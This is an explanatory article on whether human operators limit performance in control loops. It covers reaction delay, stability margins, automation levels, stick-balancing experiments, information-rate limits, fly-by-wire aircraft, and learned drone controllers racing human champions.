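# Whether human-in-the-loop designs cap performance in control tasks

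## Where a person can sit in a control loop, and what a cap would mean

In human-in-the-loop control, a person helps run a system that continually measures and corrects its own state. Pilots, drivers, crane operators, anaesthetists and power-grid dispatchers all work this way, usually with a computer that does part of the measuring and correcting. As the computers get better, it becomes less obvious what the person adds, and some engineers suspect that the person now limits the whole system's performance. Testing that suspicion requires some terms from control engineering and a clear definition of "limits".

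### Feedback, delay and stability

A driver crossing a bridge meets a gust from the left. The car drifts right, and the driver sees and feels the drift, steers left, watches the result and adjusts again. Engineers call this a control loop, a repeated cycle of measuring a state, choosing a correction and applying it. The car is the plant, the thing being controlled, and the driver is the controller. In *Some experimental and theoretical analyses on the disturbed motion of the vehicle*, Tsuchiya, Harada and Watari studied drivers in crosswind gusts and lane changes and found three phases common to them: a lag without steering, an instinctive turn of the wheel based on experience, and a series of adjustments that return the car to the desired path.

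The lag is part of the loop's effective delay, the time between a change in the plant and the controller's response to it. Delay does harm because each correction is based on a position the car has already left. In a simplified example, suppose a gust puts the car 40 centimetres off its line and the driver makes one correction per time step. With no delay, a correction of 40 centimetres returns the car to its line. If each correction is instead based on the offset one step earlier, the car stays at 40 for a step because no correction has arrived yet, then moves to 0. The next correction is still based on the old 40, so the car goes to −40, stays there for a step, passes back through 0 and returns to 40, and the cycle repeats indefinitely.

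A driver who corrects only half of the offset does better. The positions run 40, 40, 20, 0, −10, −10, −5 as the swings die away. With corrections one and a half times the offset, they run 40, 40, −20, −80, −50, 70, 145, and the car leaves the road. A loop is stable when disturbances die away and unstable when they grow. Delay therefore limits how strongly a controller can correct, and gentler corrections leave the car off its line for longer. Something similar happens on real roads. Drivers damp slow gusts well, but when gusts arrive a little more than once a second, the steering can synchronize with the car's sway and increase it.

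Most systems contain several nested loops. *The "Out-of-the-Loop" concept in automated driving* (Merat, Seppelt and colleagues, 2018) describes three for a car. The innermost keeps speed and lane position over milliseconds to seconds, the middle one handles manoeuvres such as lane changes over seconds to minutes, and the outermost handles navigation over minutes to hours. More generally, a fast inner loop keeps the plant stable, and a slower outer loop sets its goals. Half a second of delay can ruin the inner loop of a fast vehicle without affecting the choice of route.

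### From manual control to none

Control arrangements range from manual control, in which a person issues every command, to full automation, in which the machine issues them all and nobody watches. Sheridan and Verplank (1978) studied the arrangements between these extremes in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, which covers remotely operated underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. Much of the field still uses their terms. A person and a computer share control when they work on the same task at the same time, as when a lane-keeping system applies torque to the steering wheel while the driver also holds it. They trade control when they take turns, as when a driver switches on cruise control and later brakes to cancel it. In supervisory control, the machine acts while a person sets goals, monitors and can intervene. These categories overlap, since a person who has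 traded control away usually supervises until the next takeover (the moment the person assumes control from the machine). One car can also combine them, with shared control of steering and traded control of speed.

Sheridan and Verplank also drew up a ten-step scale of how much of a decision the computer handles. In paraphrase:

| Level | Division of the work |
|---|---|
| 1 | The person does the whole job, up to handing it to the computer to carry out |
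| 2 | The computer lists the options |
| 3 | The computer lists options and suggests one, which the person may ignore |
| 4 | The computer selects an action, and the person may or may not take it |
| 5 | The computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves |
| 6 | The computer selects an action and leaves the person time to stop it |
| 7 | The computer does the whole job and always reports what it did |
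| 8 | The computer does the whole job and reports only if the person asks |
| 9 | The computer does the whole job and determines whether to report |
| 10 | The computer determines whether to do the job at all, and whether to report |

The step from level 5 to level 6 matters most for the question of a cap. At level 5 the machine waits for the person to respond, so the person's reading and thinking time adds directly to the loop's effective delay. At level 6 the machine acts unless the person vetoes the action within a time the designer fixed in advance, so a distracted operator cannot lengthen the delay.

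A single scale of automation poorly describes a system that automates its sensing completely and its choices hardly at all. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) splits the work into four functions, each of which can have its own level: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding on an action and carrying the action out. For example, a diabetic patient may have a sensor that measures glucose, software that forecasts blood sugar and a pump that delivers insulin, all automatically, but may still have to approve the dose. Three of the four functions then run at machine speed, while the loop as a whole runs at the patient's speed. The paper also warns that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it, which applies to any plan for moving people out of a loop.

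The phrases "in the loop" and "out of the loop" have been used more loosely. Merat and colleagues trace an early use to a 1972 American patent for automated aircraft control, where it meant that a computer could direct the planes without the controller. Their own definitions, which a working group of researchers and car makers from Europe, North America and Japan agreed on, depend on whether the driver has physical control and whether the driver is monitoring the situation. A driver who does both is in the loop. One who monitors without physical control is on the loop. A driver who is not monitoring is out of the loop, even with both hands on the wheel. Monitoring requires the driver to understand how the situation will develop, as well as look at the road. The group treats the three states as regions of a continuum.

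Policy documents and engineers often use "human-in-the-loop" more broadly, to include systems where the person is, strictly speaking, on the loop, watching a machine that does the steering. This broader sense is the useful one for asking about performance, as long as we keep track of where the person sits.

### Three claims inside "humans cap performance"

A performance cap is a limit on the whole system's performance that exists because a person is part of the system. People who say there is such a cap may mean any of three different things.

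They may mean a hard limit, where no person can control the plant at all. The toy car stays wherever the gust left it if nobody steers, but some plants move away from their set point by themselves. Let the offset multiply by a factor *a* at every step, and let the controller subtract *k* times the offset of one step earlier. Then *k* must be larger than *a* − 1 to overcome the growth and smaller than 1 to avoid ever wider swings. When *a* reaches 2, so that the offset doubles within the delay, no value of *k* satisfies both conditions and this kind of correction fails. A controller that predicts can handle faster growth, but only as far as its predictions and available force allow. Some military aircraft are so unstable that a computer must run the inner loop, and they cannot fly if it fails. Their pilots still work in the outer loop. A hard limit therefore excludes people from one place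 in the system but not from the others. The limit depends on human reaction time and on how much information a person can process per second.

A second, relative claim is that the person and the machine together do the job worse than the machine would alone, even though each can do it. Late takeovers, badly blended commands and needless interventions could all cause this. Testing the claim requires running the machine alone, which nobody has done for many real systems, either because the law forbids it or because the machine cannot yet finish the job unaided.

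The remaining claim is about throughput: work queues up behind each human decision, even though the decision itself may be excellent. A dispatcher who takes 30 seconds to approve an order can release at most 120 orders an hour, however quickly the software proposes them. Hiring a second dispatcher will raise that figure, but a better planning algorithm will not. Adding people does nothing against a hard limit, however, and may make a relative loss worse.

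### Augmentation and synergy

Testing the relative claim requires a measure, and the choice of measure can reverse the conclusion. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) gives definitions that carry over directly to control. If P is the score of the person alone, M the score of the machine alone and T the score of the team, then human augmentation means that T is greater than P, and synergy means that T is greater than both P and M.

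Suppose a crane operator working alone sets down 60 of 100 loads within the permitted margin, the crane's computer running unattended sets down 80, and the two together set down 72. The team beats the operator by 12 loads, so there is human augmentation, but it falls 8 short of the computer, so there is no synergy. Whether a manager reports the combined system as a success or a loss therefore depends on whether they compare it with operators working alone or with the unattended crane.

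However, a lack of synergy does not by itself show that the person is lowering performance. If the first two scores were swapped, so that the operator scored 80 alone and the computer 60, a team score of 72 would miss synergy by the same margin, but the operator would now do worse with the computer than alone. The relative cap specifically requires T to be less than M.

Vaccaro and colleagues think that most people who talk about the promise of human-machine teams have synergy in mind, since otherwise they would use whichever of the two is better. They accept augmentation as the right measure where legal, ethical or safety reasons rule out full automation. Much of the research can only test for augmentation. In an updated synthesis of experiments with generative AI, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026, *AutoAnalysis*) collected 1,955 comparisons of teams with people working alone, and only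 171 of them included a score for the AI alone.

### Ordinary hours and rare failures

All of these scores are averages, which can hide the cases a person is there to handle. In another example with invented figures, a delivery drone flying alone has a routine cost of 1 unit per trip, but one trip in 1,000 meets a fault that the software cannot handle, at a cost of 5,000. Faults therefore add an average of 5 units per trip, for a total of 6. A remote pilot slows everything down and raises the routine cost to 3. If the pilot rescues half of the faulty trips, the faults add only 2.5 and the total falls to 5.5, even though the pilot makes 999 trips in 1,000 worse. If the pilot rescues only a quarter of them, the total is 6.75 and the drone should fly alone. The break-even point is a rescue rate of 40 per cent.

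Whether the pilot helps overall therefore depends on how often the machine fails badly and how often the person catches the failure. Ordinary experiments measure both poorly. A trial of 200 trips has less than a one in five chance of including a fault, so it will usually record the pilot's drawbacks and none of the benefit. Researchers can stage failures, but participants who expect a failure may watch more closely than a pilot in the third uneventful month of a job.

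A single design can also improve one kind of performance while worsening the other. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, Endsley and Kaber (1999) found that people in a simulated control task gained most when the machine carried out the actions, but only while everything worked. When the automation failed, the same arrangement hurt recovery. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that in high-stakes decisions, it may be worth including people even where an AI is more accurate on average, if they reduce the number of rare and very damaging errors. Whether they do has to be tested, and the answer may differ from one plant to the next.

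The argument that human involvement caps performance rests mainly on routine operation. A machine reacts faster than a person, does not tire and can attend to many signals at once, so every function left to a person limits the loop to human speed. On this view, a person who merely watches is also a weak safeguard, because someone with nothing to do for hours is badly prepared to act within seconds, and the machine's advantage over people will grow as machines improve. Defenders of the human role argue that a machine's good scores come from conditions its designers foresaw. Outside those conditions, they say, a person can notice that the machine's model no longer fits and do something that nobody programmed. They add that someone must answer for the outcome, which a machine cannot do. Lee and Seppelt, in *Human Factors in Automation Design*, go further, arguing that the role of people becomes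 more important as automation grows more powerful, and that designers who automate to reduce human involvement are often disappointed for this reason.

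## How reaction delay and information rate limit a human controller

A driver whose corrections arrive late has to make them gently, or the car swings wider and wider. Engineers began to quantify this trade-off during the Second World War, when the British electrical engineer Arnold Tustin measured how men aimed a power-driven gun. Tustin hoped that their movements would follow roughly linear laws, so that automatic control theory would also apply to manual control. Later work on pilots largely supported this, and it gives the simplest estimate of how much a person's delay limits control.

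### The crossover model

*Mathematical Models of Human Pilot Behavior* (McRuer and Krendel, 1974) summarizes three decades of measurements of human controllers. In the basic experiment, a line wanders unpredictably across a display and an operator uses a stick to hold it on a fixed mark. The experimenters vary the plant, meaning how the stick affects the line. When the stick set the line's speed, the operator's movements looked like a scaled copy of the error, delayed by about 0.14 seconds. When it set the line's position, the operator built up each correction gradually. When it set the line's acceleration, as the thrusters of an undamped spacecraft do, the operator had to respond mainly to how fast the error was changing, and the delay rose to 0.43 seconds.

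People therefore change their own behaviour to suit the plant, and they do so in such a way that person and plant together behave much the same each time. The crossover model describes that combined behaviour. It treats a signal as a mixture of regular swings, each with a frequency ω in radians per second (one full swing per second is about 6.3). At each frequency the loop has a gain, which is the size of the response relative to the error, and a phase lag, which is how far the response trails behind the error. Near the frequency that matters most for stability, person and plant together follow

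G(jω) = ω_c · e^(−jωτ) / (jω)

Here τ is the effective delay, j is the imaginary unit, which represents the lag, and ω_c is the crossover frequency, at which the gain equals one. The loop removes most of the error at frequencies below ω_c but little of it above. A person who corrects more forcefully raises ω_c and so follows faster changes.

The delay determines how far ω_c can rise. The jω in the denominator makes the response trail by a quarter of a swing, or π/2 radians, at every frequency, and the delay adds another ωτ radians. If the total at crossover reaches half a swing, or π radians, each correction arrives just in time to feed the next swing, and the oscillation never dies away. The phase margin is the distance from that point:

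phase margin = π − π/2 − ω_c·τ = π/2 − ω_c·τ

The loop is stable only while the margin is positive, and designers prefer to keep some in reserve. A margin of 45 degrees, or π/4, allows a crossover frequency of π/(4τ). With a delay of 0.3 seconds, in the middle of the range that McRuer and Krendel report, the limit is about 2.6 radians per second. A computer with a delay of 0.02 seconds could reach about 39. *Manual Control II*, a set of MIT OpenCourseWare lecture slides, gives a typical human delay of 0.1 to 0.25 seconds and identifies the pilot's own dynamics as the ultimate limit on crossover frequency.

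McRuer and Krendel's 1/3 Law estimates tracking error from the crossover frequency ω_c. If the signal to be followed contains frequencies up to ω_i, the mean squared error is about (1/3)(ω_i/ω_c)² of the mean squared signal. The table applies the rule to a signal with frequencies up to 1 radian per second, always with a 45-degree margin.

| Effective delay (seconds) | Highest crossover frequency (radians per second) | Typical error, as a share of the signal |
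|---|---|---|
| 0.43 | 1.8 | 32% |
| 0.30 | 2.6 | 22% |
| 0.14 | 5.6 | 10% |
| 0.02 | 39 | 1.5% |

A person with a delay of 0.3 seconds has fifteen times the computer's error because the person's delay is fifteen times as long. This is a relative cap on the person's performance, and more effort can't remove it.

The individual delays are rough estimates that McRuer and Krendel read by eye from recorded traces, nearly all from a single highly trained subject. The model rests on far more data, but it describes a practised person who gives the task full attention and sees only the current error. A driver on a clear road also sees the next bend and can start to turn before any error exists. Delay therefore impairs a driver's control much more in a gust, which the driver can't see coming, than on a winding road. The computer's row is a best case, because it holds only if the motors and the plant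 can keep up with the commands.

### When the margin runs out

A stable aircraft and a competent pilot can together produce an oscillation that neither would produce alone, called a pilot-induced oscillation. It starts when the phase margin falls to zero. With a pilot delay of 0.3 seconds and a crossover frequency of 2.6 radians per second, the margin is 45 degrees. It disappears if the pilot corrects twice as forcefully, which raises the crossover frequency to 5.2, or if the total delay doubles to 0.6 seconds. The nose then rises and falls with a period of four times the delay, which is 1.2 seconds in the first case and 2.4 in the second. The pilot pushes because the nose is high, but by the time the push takes effect the nose is already falling, and the push drives it lower. Any further increase in force or delay makes the swings grow.

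Both changes tend to happen at bad moments, such as close to the runway, when a pilot wants tight control and so corrects more forcefully. Large, quick stick movements can also demand more speed than the control surfaces can reach, so the surfaces lag behind the commands and add to the delay. Easing off the stick lowers the crossover frequency and restores the margin, but a pilot who sees the ground approaching has strong reason to correct harder.

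McRuer and Krendel's traces show a mild version of this. When the stick controlled the line's acceleration, the output had a nearly regular oscillation that was absent from the signal the operator was following. They attribute such oscillations to weak damping, which accompanies a high gain and a small phase margin. The operator was still in control, but with little stability margin.

Even when a pilot succeeds in holding a difficult plant steady, McRuer and Krendel note that the task adds to workload, demands concentration and reduces the pilot's ability to cope with the unexpected. A pilot who uses most of their attention to keep the aircraft steady will catch fewer of the rare faults that justify having a pilot.

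### The shortest stick a person can balance

In the tracking task, delay mainly reduces the operator's accuracy. An unstable plant, which drifts further and further from its target if left alone, imposes a harder limit. Engineers often study this limit with a stick balanced on a fingertip. A stick of length *L* tilted by a small angle φ topples with an angular acceleration of *a*φ, where *a* = 3*g*/(2*L*) and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. Shorter sticks have a larger *a* and fall faster, which is why a broom is easier to balance than a pencil.

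Suppose that the person moves the hand in proportion to the tilt and to the speed of tilting, both as they were τ seconds ago. Control engineers call this delayed proportional-derivative feedback. With *p* and *d* for the strengths of the two responses, the tilt obeys

φ″(t) = *a*·φ(t) − *p*·φ(t − τ) − *d*·φ′(t − τ)

The response to tilt has to be strong enough to overcome the toppling, so *p* must exceed *a*. If either response is too strong, the stick swings ever wider, as the car did. Between these extremes lies a region of workable values for *p* and *d*. As the stick gets shorter the region shrinks towards the corner where *p* = *a* and *d* = *a*τ. To find where it vanishes, put those two values into the equation and approximate the delayed terms for slow movements, with φ(t − τ) ≈ φ − τφ′ + ½τ²φ″ and φ′(t − τ) ≈ φ′ − τφ″. Everything cancels except

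φ″ · (1 − ½*a*τ²) = 0

The bracket acts as the inertia left to the stick after the late corrections have eaten into it. It reaches zero when *a*τ² = 2, and for any shorter stick no choice of *p* and *d* works. Substituting for *a* gives the shortest stick that this kind of control can balance:

*L* = (3/4)·*g*·τ²

With a delay of 0.23 seconds, the limit is 0.39 metres. With a delay of 0.02 seconds, it is 3 millimetres, although a real robot's sensors and motors would restrict it long before that. The limit is proportional to the square of the delay, so halving the delay reduces the limit to a quarter.

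Kovacs, Milton and Insperger (2019), in *Virtual stick balancing*, tested the formula by changing the delay. Their 27 participants used a mouse to move the bottom of a simulated stick on a screen. The participants' reaction delay averaged 0.27 seconds on this task, the equipment contributed another 0.12, and the researchers added between 0 and 0.3 seconds in steps of 0.05. At each step, they varied the stick's length to find the shortest one that the participant could balance for 20 seconds in at least one of five attempts. All the sticks looked equally long on the screen, so only their behaviour changed.

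The length of the shortest stick each person could balance grew with the square of the total delay, as the formula predicts, and the fit was good (R² above 0.85) for 21 of the 27 people. Differences in strength, talent or motivation cannot explain this result, because the same person did worse when the computer delayed the picture and the mouse signal. Everyone's shortest stick was longer than the formula's minimum, which for someone with average reactions is about 1.1 metres with no added delay and about 3.5 metres with the full added delay.

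Kovacs and colleagues attribute the shortfall to imprecise sensing and movement. In their model, a 10 per cent error in the response to tilt more than doubles the length of the shortest stick a person can balance. From each person's results, they calculated the largest possible error in each response, assuming no error in the other. These upper bounds averaged 14 per cent for the response to tilt and 40 per cent for the response to the speed of tilt. The participants were beginners with ten minutes of practice, so their results apply better to someone controlling an unfamiliar system, such as a driver making a first emergency swerve, than to an expert.

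### How experts get past the simple limit

In *Control at stability's edge minimizes energetic costs*, Milton, Meyer and colleagues (2016) looked for expert stick balancers. They started 66 students on a 56-centimetre wooden stick and dropped those who made little progress. The remaining group included 24 people who could balance it for 240 seconds by day 16, and six of these formed the expert group. All six could balance a 39-centimetre stick for that long, and two could do the same with a 32-centimetre stick. Nobody could balance a stick shorter than 20 centimetres.

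To measure the delay, the researchers fitted three of the experts with glasses that went black for half a second or longer. The experts made their first correction 0.22 to 0.24 seconds after sight returned. Insperger and Milton (2017), in *Stick balancing with feedback delay, sensory dead zone, acceleration and jerk limitation*, note that the 39-centimetre limit for a delay of 0.23 seconds assumes perfect senses and movements. They conclude that experts who balance shorter sticks must be doing something better than reacting to delayed information about the stick's tilt and speed.

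The gap is modest, and the conclusion probably holds. A delay of 0.21 seconds would bring the limit down to 32 centimetres, and the researchers measured the delay of only three people, including just one of the two who reached 32 centimetres. Even so, the lowest measured delay, 0.22 seconds, gives a limit of 36 centimetres, and the virtual-stick participants all fell well short of the ideal.

Prediction is the leading explanation. A predicting controller starts from the state of the stick 0.23 seconds ago and calculates its present tilt, using a model of how sticks fall and a record of every push the hand has made since then. It then corrects the calculated tilt instead of the old one it observed. If its model of the stick and the hand is exact, this eliminates the delay from the control loop. Insperger and Milton simulated such a controller with realistic limits on the hand's reach, acceleration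 and jerk. Like an expert, the simulated controller could not detect tilts below 0.8 degrees. It balanced sticks as short as 6 centimetres.

Real experts do not come close to balancing a 6-centimetre stick, because the instability that topples the stick also magnifies any error in the starting point of a prediction. Over 0.23 seconds, an error in the observed tilt grows about 2.5 times for a 32-centimetre stick and about 18 times for a 6-centimetre one. Prediction therefore replaces the limit set by delay with one set by the accuracy of the person's senses and internal model. The model also takes time to learn. The two people who reached 32 centimetres had practised for 30 and 85 days.

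The evidence that experts predict is weaker than the evidence that they beat the simple limit. Milton and colleagues compared three kinds of controller with the shortest sticks that people could balance, and the controller that reacts to delayed tilt, speed and acceleration matched best. They still favour prediction because human vision is poor at detecting acceleration, which is a reasonable argument but does not come from their data. *Controlling stick balancing on a linear track* compared a predicting model with a simple delayed one for 31 people who balanced a stick on a cart. The delayed model fitted better, whether people had practised for one day or many.

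*Stabilization of a Cart Inverted Pendulum* gives another account, in which the person corrects in bursts and lets the stick move freely in between. In simulations of this strategy, the 32-centimetre limit corresponds to an uncertainty of about 25 per cent in where the stick is relative to a path along which it would right itself. Reducing the uncertainty to 20 per cent would lower the limit to 26 centimetres. This account also requires the person to learn internal models through long trial and error. The three accounts disagree on the mechanism, but in two of them human skill depends on the quality of a learned model.

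A computer can also predict, and its shorter delay means it doesn't have to predict as far ahead. With a delay of 0.02 seconds, an error in the tilt of the 32-centimetre stick grows by less than 1 per cent before the correction arrives. Skill narrows the gap between a person and a fast machine, but the machine stays ahead when the plant is fast and both have a good model of it. Drone and car races against expert humans have since tested that lead.

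### How much information a controller needs

Even a controller that predicts perfectly needs new measurements, because small uncertainties grow. Suppose a controller balancing a stick knows the stick's tilt only to within some range. In the time the instability takes to double the tilt, it also doubles the width of that range. One bit of new information, the answer to one well-chosen yes-or-no question, can halve the range. The controller can therefore keep the stick balanced only if it receives more than one bit per doubling time.

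Control theorists proved several versions of this data-rate theorem around the year 2000. If the unstable motions of a plant grow at rates λ₁, λ₂ and so on, then the feedback rate *R*, in bits per second, must satisfy

*R* > (λ₁ + λ₂ + …) / ln 2

Dividing by ln 2 converts each growth rate into doublings per second. The theorem applies to any controller, human or mechanical, whatever method it uses. It sets a minimum information rate that does not depend on the delay. Noise and inefficient coding both raise the rate that a real controller needs.

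A stick's tilt grows at the rate √*a*, or √(3*g*/(2*L*)). For the experts' 32-centimetre stick, this is about 6.8 per second, so the tilt doubles roughly every tenth of a second, and balancing the stick requires at least about 9.8 bits of feedback per second. This is close to a much-discussed estimate of how fast people process information.

Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits per second. They count how many different actions a person could have chosen in a given time, ignoring variations that make no difference to the task, such as how hard a typist strikes each key. An advanced typist produces 120 words a minute, or 10 characters a second. English text is so predictable that each character carries only about 1 bit, which gives 10 bits per second. By similar reasoning, a champion who memorized a scrambled Rubik's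 cube in 5.5 seconds and then solved it blindfolded took in 65 bits at about 12 per second. Simple choice-reaction experiments give about 5 bits per second, laboratory movement tasks 10 to 12, and professional play of the video game StarCraft about 10. Reading and object recognition are higher, at roughly 30 to 50. The senses take in about a billion bits per second.

*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) describes information rate as the rate at which a person removes uncertainty about the outcome of a task, and notes that all existing estimates come from a natural body using a fixed interface. A different interface might give a different number.

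The most important objection for control concerns movement. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reports that the neuroscientists Sauerbrei and Pruszynski accept the limit for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of movement, which they think occupies most of the neurons in the central nervous system and carries most of a person's information. In Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study estimating the human brain's information* (2025), Sauerbrei called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight" but thought that including unconscious tasks such as walking could reveal much higher rates. Zheng and Meister reply to an objection about unconscious processing by calculating, for example, that kittens raised among vertical stripes absorb only about 2 bits about the angles in their surroundings. But this concerns what vision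 stores over a lifetime, while balancing depends on how the body uses its senses from moment to moment.

Balancing a stick is largely unconscious control of movement, so it falls on the disputed side of that line. This alone makes it unsafe to infer that experts stop at 32 centimetres because they have reached a limit on information rate. The calculation is also weaker evidence than it looks. A stick on a fingertip can fall sideways as well as forwards and backwards. The 9.8 bits per second cover only one of these directions, and the theorem requires about 19.6 for both. The minimum rate also changes slowly with length, from 12.4 bits per second for a 20-centimetre stick to 5.5 for a one-metre stick, so almost any stick that people find challenging would have given a number near 10.

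The virtual sticks provide a more direct test of whether information rate is the bottleneck. The shortest stick people could balance grew with the square of the delay. A limit on information rate would not produce this growth, because the theorem requires the same minimum rate at every delay. People with average reactions also failed to balance sticks longer than a metre, which need only about 5 bits per second in the one direction the simulation allowed. Delay and imprecision, rather than a ceiling of 10 bits per second, explain these failures.

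The estimate is more useful for deliberate choices, where a limited information rate adds delay. Someone choosing among eight equally likely actions must resolve 3 bits, which takes 0.6 seconds at the choice-reaction experiments' rate of 5 bits per second. Even a choice between two options takes extra time. Kovacs and colleagues' participants took 227 milliseconds on average to press a button when a light flashed, and 258 milliseconds when they had to pick the correct one of two buttons. At level 5 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale, where the machine waits for approval, the wait therefore grows with the number of options the person actually considers.

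### Fast loops for the machine, slow loops for the person

People get round their own slowness by dividing control between fast and slow processes. Nakahira, Liu and colleagues (2021) studied this in *Diversity-enabled sweet spots in layered architectures and speed–accuracy trade-offs in sensorimotor control*, using a driving game modelled on mountain biking. Players steered along a winding trail while bumps disturbed the wheel, and the researchers varied the delay and precision of the steering signal. When players faced bumps and bends together, their error was about the sum of the errors from each alone. This fits a model with two layers, in which a fast but inaccurate reflex deals with the bumps and a slow but accurate planner deals with the trail. In this model, each layer's weakness does little harm in its own task, but the reflex would be too inaccurate to plan a path and the planner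 too slow to correct for a bump.

In that experiment, one person supplies both layers. Aircraft designers apply the same idea with a computer as the fast layer because of the chain of quantities that a pilot has to control. In MIT OpenCourseWare's example, the position of the ailerons (the hinged surfaces that roll the aircraft) sets the rate of roll, which accumulates into a bank angle, which accumulates into a change of heading, which accumulates into a sideways shift. Each accumulation delays the response by another quarter of a swing. Two accumulations therefore reach the half-swing limit for stability, even without the pilot's delay. The pilot or a computer has to close the inner loops, which control the earlier quantities in the chain, before either can control the later ones.

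A computer that takes over the innermost loop changes the dynamics the pilot has to control. In McRuer and Krendel's classification, the roll of some conventional aircraft comes close to the hardest case from the tracking experiment, in which the stick sets an acceleration. With an automatic damper, the stick sets a rate instead, and with a system that holds the aircraft's attitude, it sets the attitude directly. For the trained operator in those experiments, the change from acceleration to rate cut the effective delay from 0.43 seconds to 0.14. With a 45-degree phase margin, that raises the highest crossover frequency from 1.8 to 5.6 radians per second. The delay falls because the pilot no longer has to estimate how quickly the error is changing.

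Such help is indispensable for unstable military aircraft. In a conventional design, a gust that lifts the nose also produces forces that bring it down again. Designers of some fighters give up this stability for agility and lower drag, so a raised nose tends to rise further. A person can manage mild instability. McRuer and Krendel's operator controlled a plant whose error doubled about every 0.35 seconds, though this took constant attention. If a pitch disturbance doubled every 0.15 seconds, it would quadruple before a pilot with a delay of 0.3 seconds began to correct it. It would grow by only about 10 per cent before a computer with a delay of 0.02 seconds responded. The Grumman X-29, an American research aircraft of the 1980s with forward-swept wings, was unstable enough to need computer control, and its computers adjusted the control surfaces up to 40 times a second.

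Engineers call this arrangement fly-by-wire because the stick sends electrical signals to a computer and has no direct mechanical link to the control surfaces. The pilot uses the stick to command pitch or roll, and the computer works out which surface movements will achieve that while keeping the aircraft upright. Each loop has a single controller, unlike shared steering, where the car must blend two commands.

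The computer's processing and filtering, however, add delay to the pilot's loop. With a crossover frequency of 2.6 radians per second, an extra 0.1 seconds reduces a 45-degree phase margin to 30 degrees. A fly-by-wire aircraft that is steady when left alone can therefore be prone to pilot-induced oscillation if its designers neglect the delay between the stick and the response. The remedy is to shorten that delay or give the pilot a slower task. In an outer loop with a crossover frequency of 0.5 radians per second, which is fast enough to correct a heading within a few seconds, the pilot's own 0.3-second delay reduces the phase margin by only 9 degrees.

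## Learned controllers against human experts, and what human teaching adds

In 2019, an expert pilot could still beat a computer at drone racing, despite the computer's shorter delay. MAVLab, a laboratory at Delft University of Technology, had just won a million-dollar contest for autonomous drones when its drone flew against Gabriel Kocher, a professional pilot. Kocher finished the course in six seconds and the drone in 11 (Fortune, 2019). Since then, engineers have increasingly used learned controllers, which are neural networks that acquire their behaviour through training, and have tested them against human experts.

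### Racing drones

Human drone racers steer through a series of gates while wearing goggles that show live video from a camera on the drone. Their sticks set the total thrust and the speed of rotation, and a small computer on the drone calculates the motor speeds. A human-piloted racing drone therefore relies on automatic control in its innermost loop, as a fly-by-wire aircraft does.

Swift, a drone from the University of Zurich and Intel Labs, was the first to beat human champions in head-to-head races. Its network issued the same thrust and rotation commands as a human pilot. It was trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions, usually in simulation, and learns to favour those that earn more of a numerical reward. Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, report that Swift won 15 of 25 races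 against three champions and set the fastest time. Swift took about 40 milliseconds to act on what it sensed, against roughly 220 for the pilots, who were about as quick as the expert stick balancers. Of its ten defeats, four came from hitting the opponent, four from hitting a gate and only two from flying more slowly.

Swift raced in a controlled indoor setting with a stereo camera. MAVLab's later drone, MonoRace, used a single camera and won at an event that others organized. *Science Robotics* published the work in October 2026. In *An AI-racing drone beat the best humans and set a world record*, DeGeurin (2026) treats the move out of the laboratory as the main advance on Swift.

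The event took place in Abu Dhabi in April 2025. Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues (2026), in *MonoRace*, describe a 100 by 30 metre hall with 11 square gates, with openings 1.5 metres wide. In one manoeuvre, the drones flew through an upper gate, then straight down and back through a lower one. A race was two laps, timed from the first passage of gate 1 to the second passage of gate 11. The organizers supplied the autonomous teams' drones and banned outside positioning aids, so each drone had only its camera and an inertial measurement unit, which senses acceleration and rotation.

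MonoRace turns images from a camera that takes 90 pictures a second into motor commands. A neural network marks the pixels that belong to gates, and a second program finds the gates' corners. Using the gates' known positions, the software calculates the drone's position from where the corners appear in the picture. A filter then combines that position with the inertial measurements. The drone moves while the software processes each picture, so the filter works out where the drone was when the camera took the picture and adds the motion measured since. Expert stick balancers may compensate for delay in a similar way, but the drone's delay is much shorter. In simulations with an image delay of 17 milliseconds, this correction reduced the typical position error from 29 centimetres to 10.

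The last step is a very small network, with three layers of 64 artificial neurons. It takes in 24 numbers describing the drone's motion and the next two gates, and sends commands to the four motors 500 times a second. There is no separate inner loop. Bahnam and colleagues argue that a conventional inner loop becomes unpredictable when the motors are near their limits, which is where a racing drone flies. The motors are slower than the network, with a typical response time of about 25 milliseconds, so the whole drone takes longer than 2 milliseconds to react.

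The network learned entirely in simulation, without copying a human pilot. At each step it earned a reward for progress towards the next gate:

progress reward = λ · min(d_before − d_after, v_max · Δt)

Here d is the distance to the gate, Δt is the length of the step and λ sets how much progress counts. The second term caps the reward, so flying faster than v_max earns nothing extra. A low v_max produces slower, safer flight. The network lost points for crashing, spinning quickly, passing a gate off-centre or letting the next gate leave the camera's view. The researchers added a penalty for abrupt motor commands after an early version switched the motors between minimum and maximum so often that they overheated.

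A simulated drone never matches a real one, so the researchers randomly varied drag, thrust, motor response and other physical parameters in every training run, typically by up to 40 or 50 per cent. They also made the simulated openings only 40 to 55 centimetres wide, which left room for the size of the real drone and for errors. On the fastest real lap, the network kept control even though the forces on the drone differed substantially from those in the nominal model.

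MonoRace first won a 15-minute time trial against the other autonomous teams, then entered a knockout tournament against human pilots. MAVLab's *Autonomous Drone from TU Delft Defeats Human Champions in Historic Racing First* identifies the pilots as former world champions of the Drone Champions League.

| Round | MonoRace (seconds) | Human opponent (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Quarter-final | 17.18 | Vicent, no finishing time |
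| Semi-final | 16.59 | Killian Rousseau, no finishing time |
| Final | No finishing time | Yuki, no finishing time |

MonoRace won all three rounds, but none of them allows a direct comparison of finishing times, so the best available substitute is the pilots' times in other heats. Rousseau's best was 19.71 seconds, about three seconds slower than MonoRace's semi-final time, and Yuki's was 20.74. MonoRace was therefore probably faster than the human pilots. However, many heats depended on who finished the course at all. Rousseau and Yuki reached the later rounds by beating autonomous drones that recorded no time, and Rousseau finished half a second behind another autonomous drone in the heat for third place.

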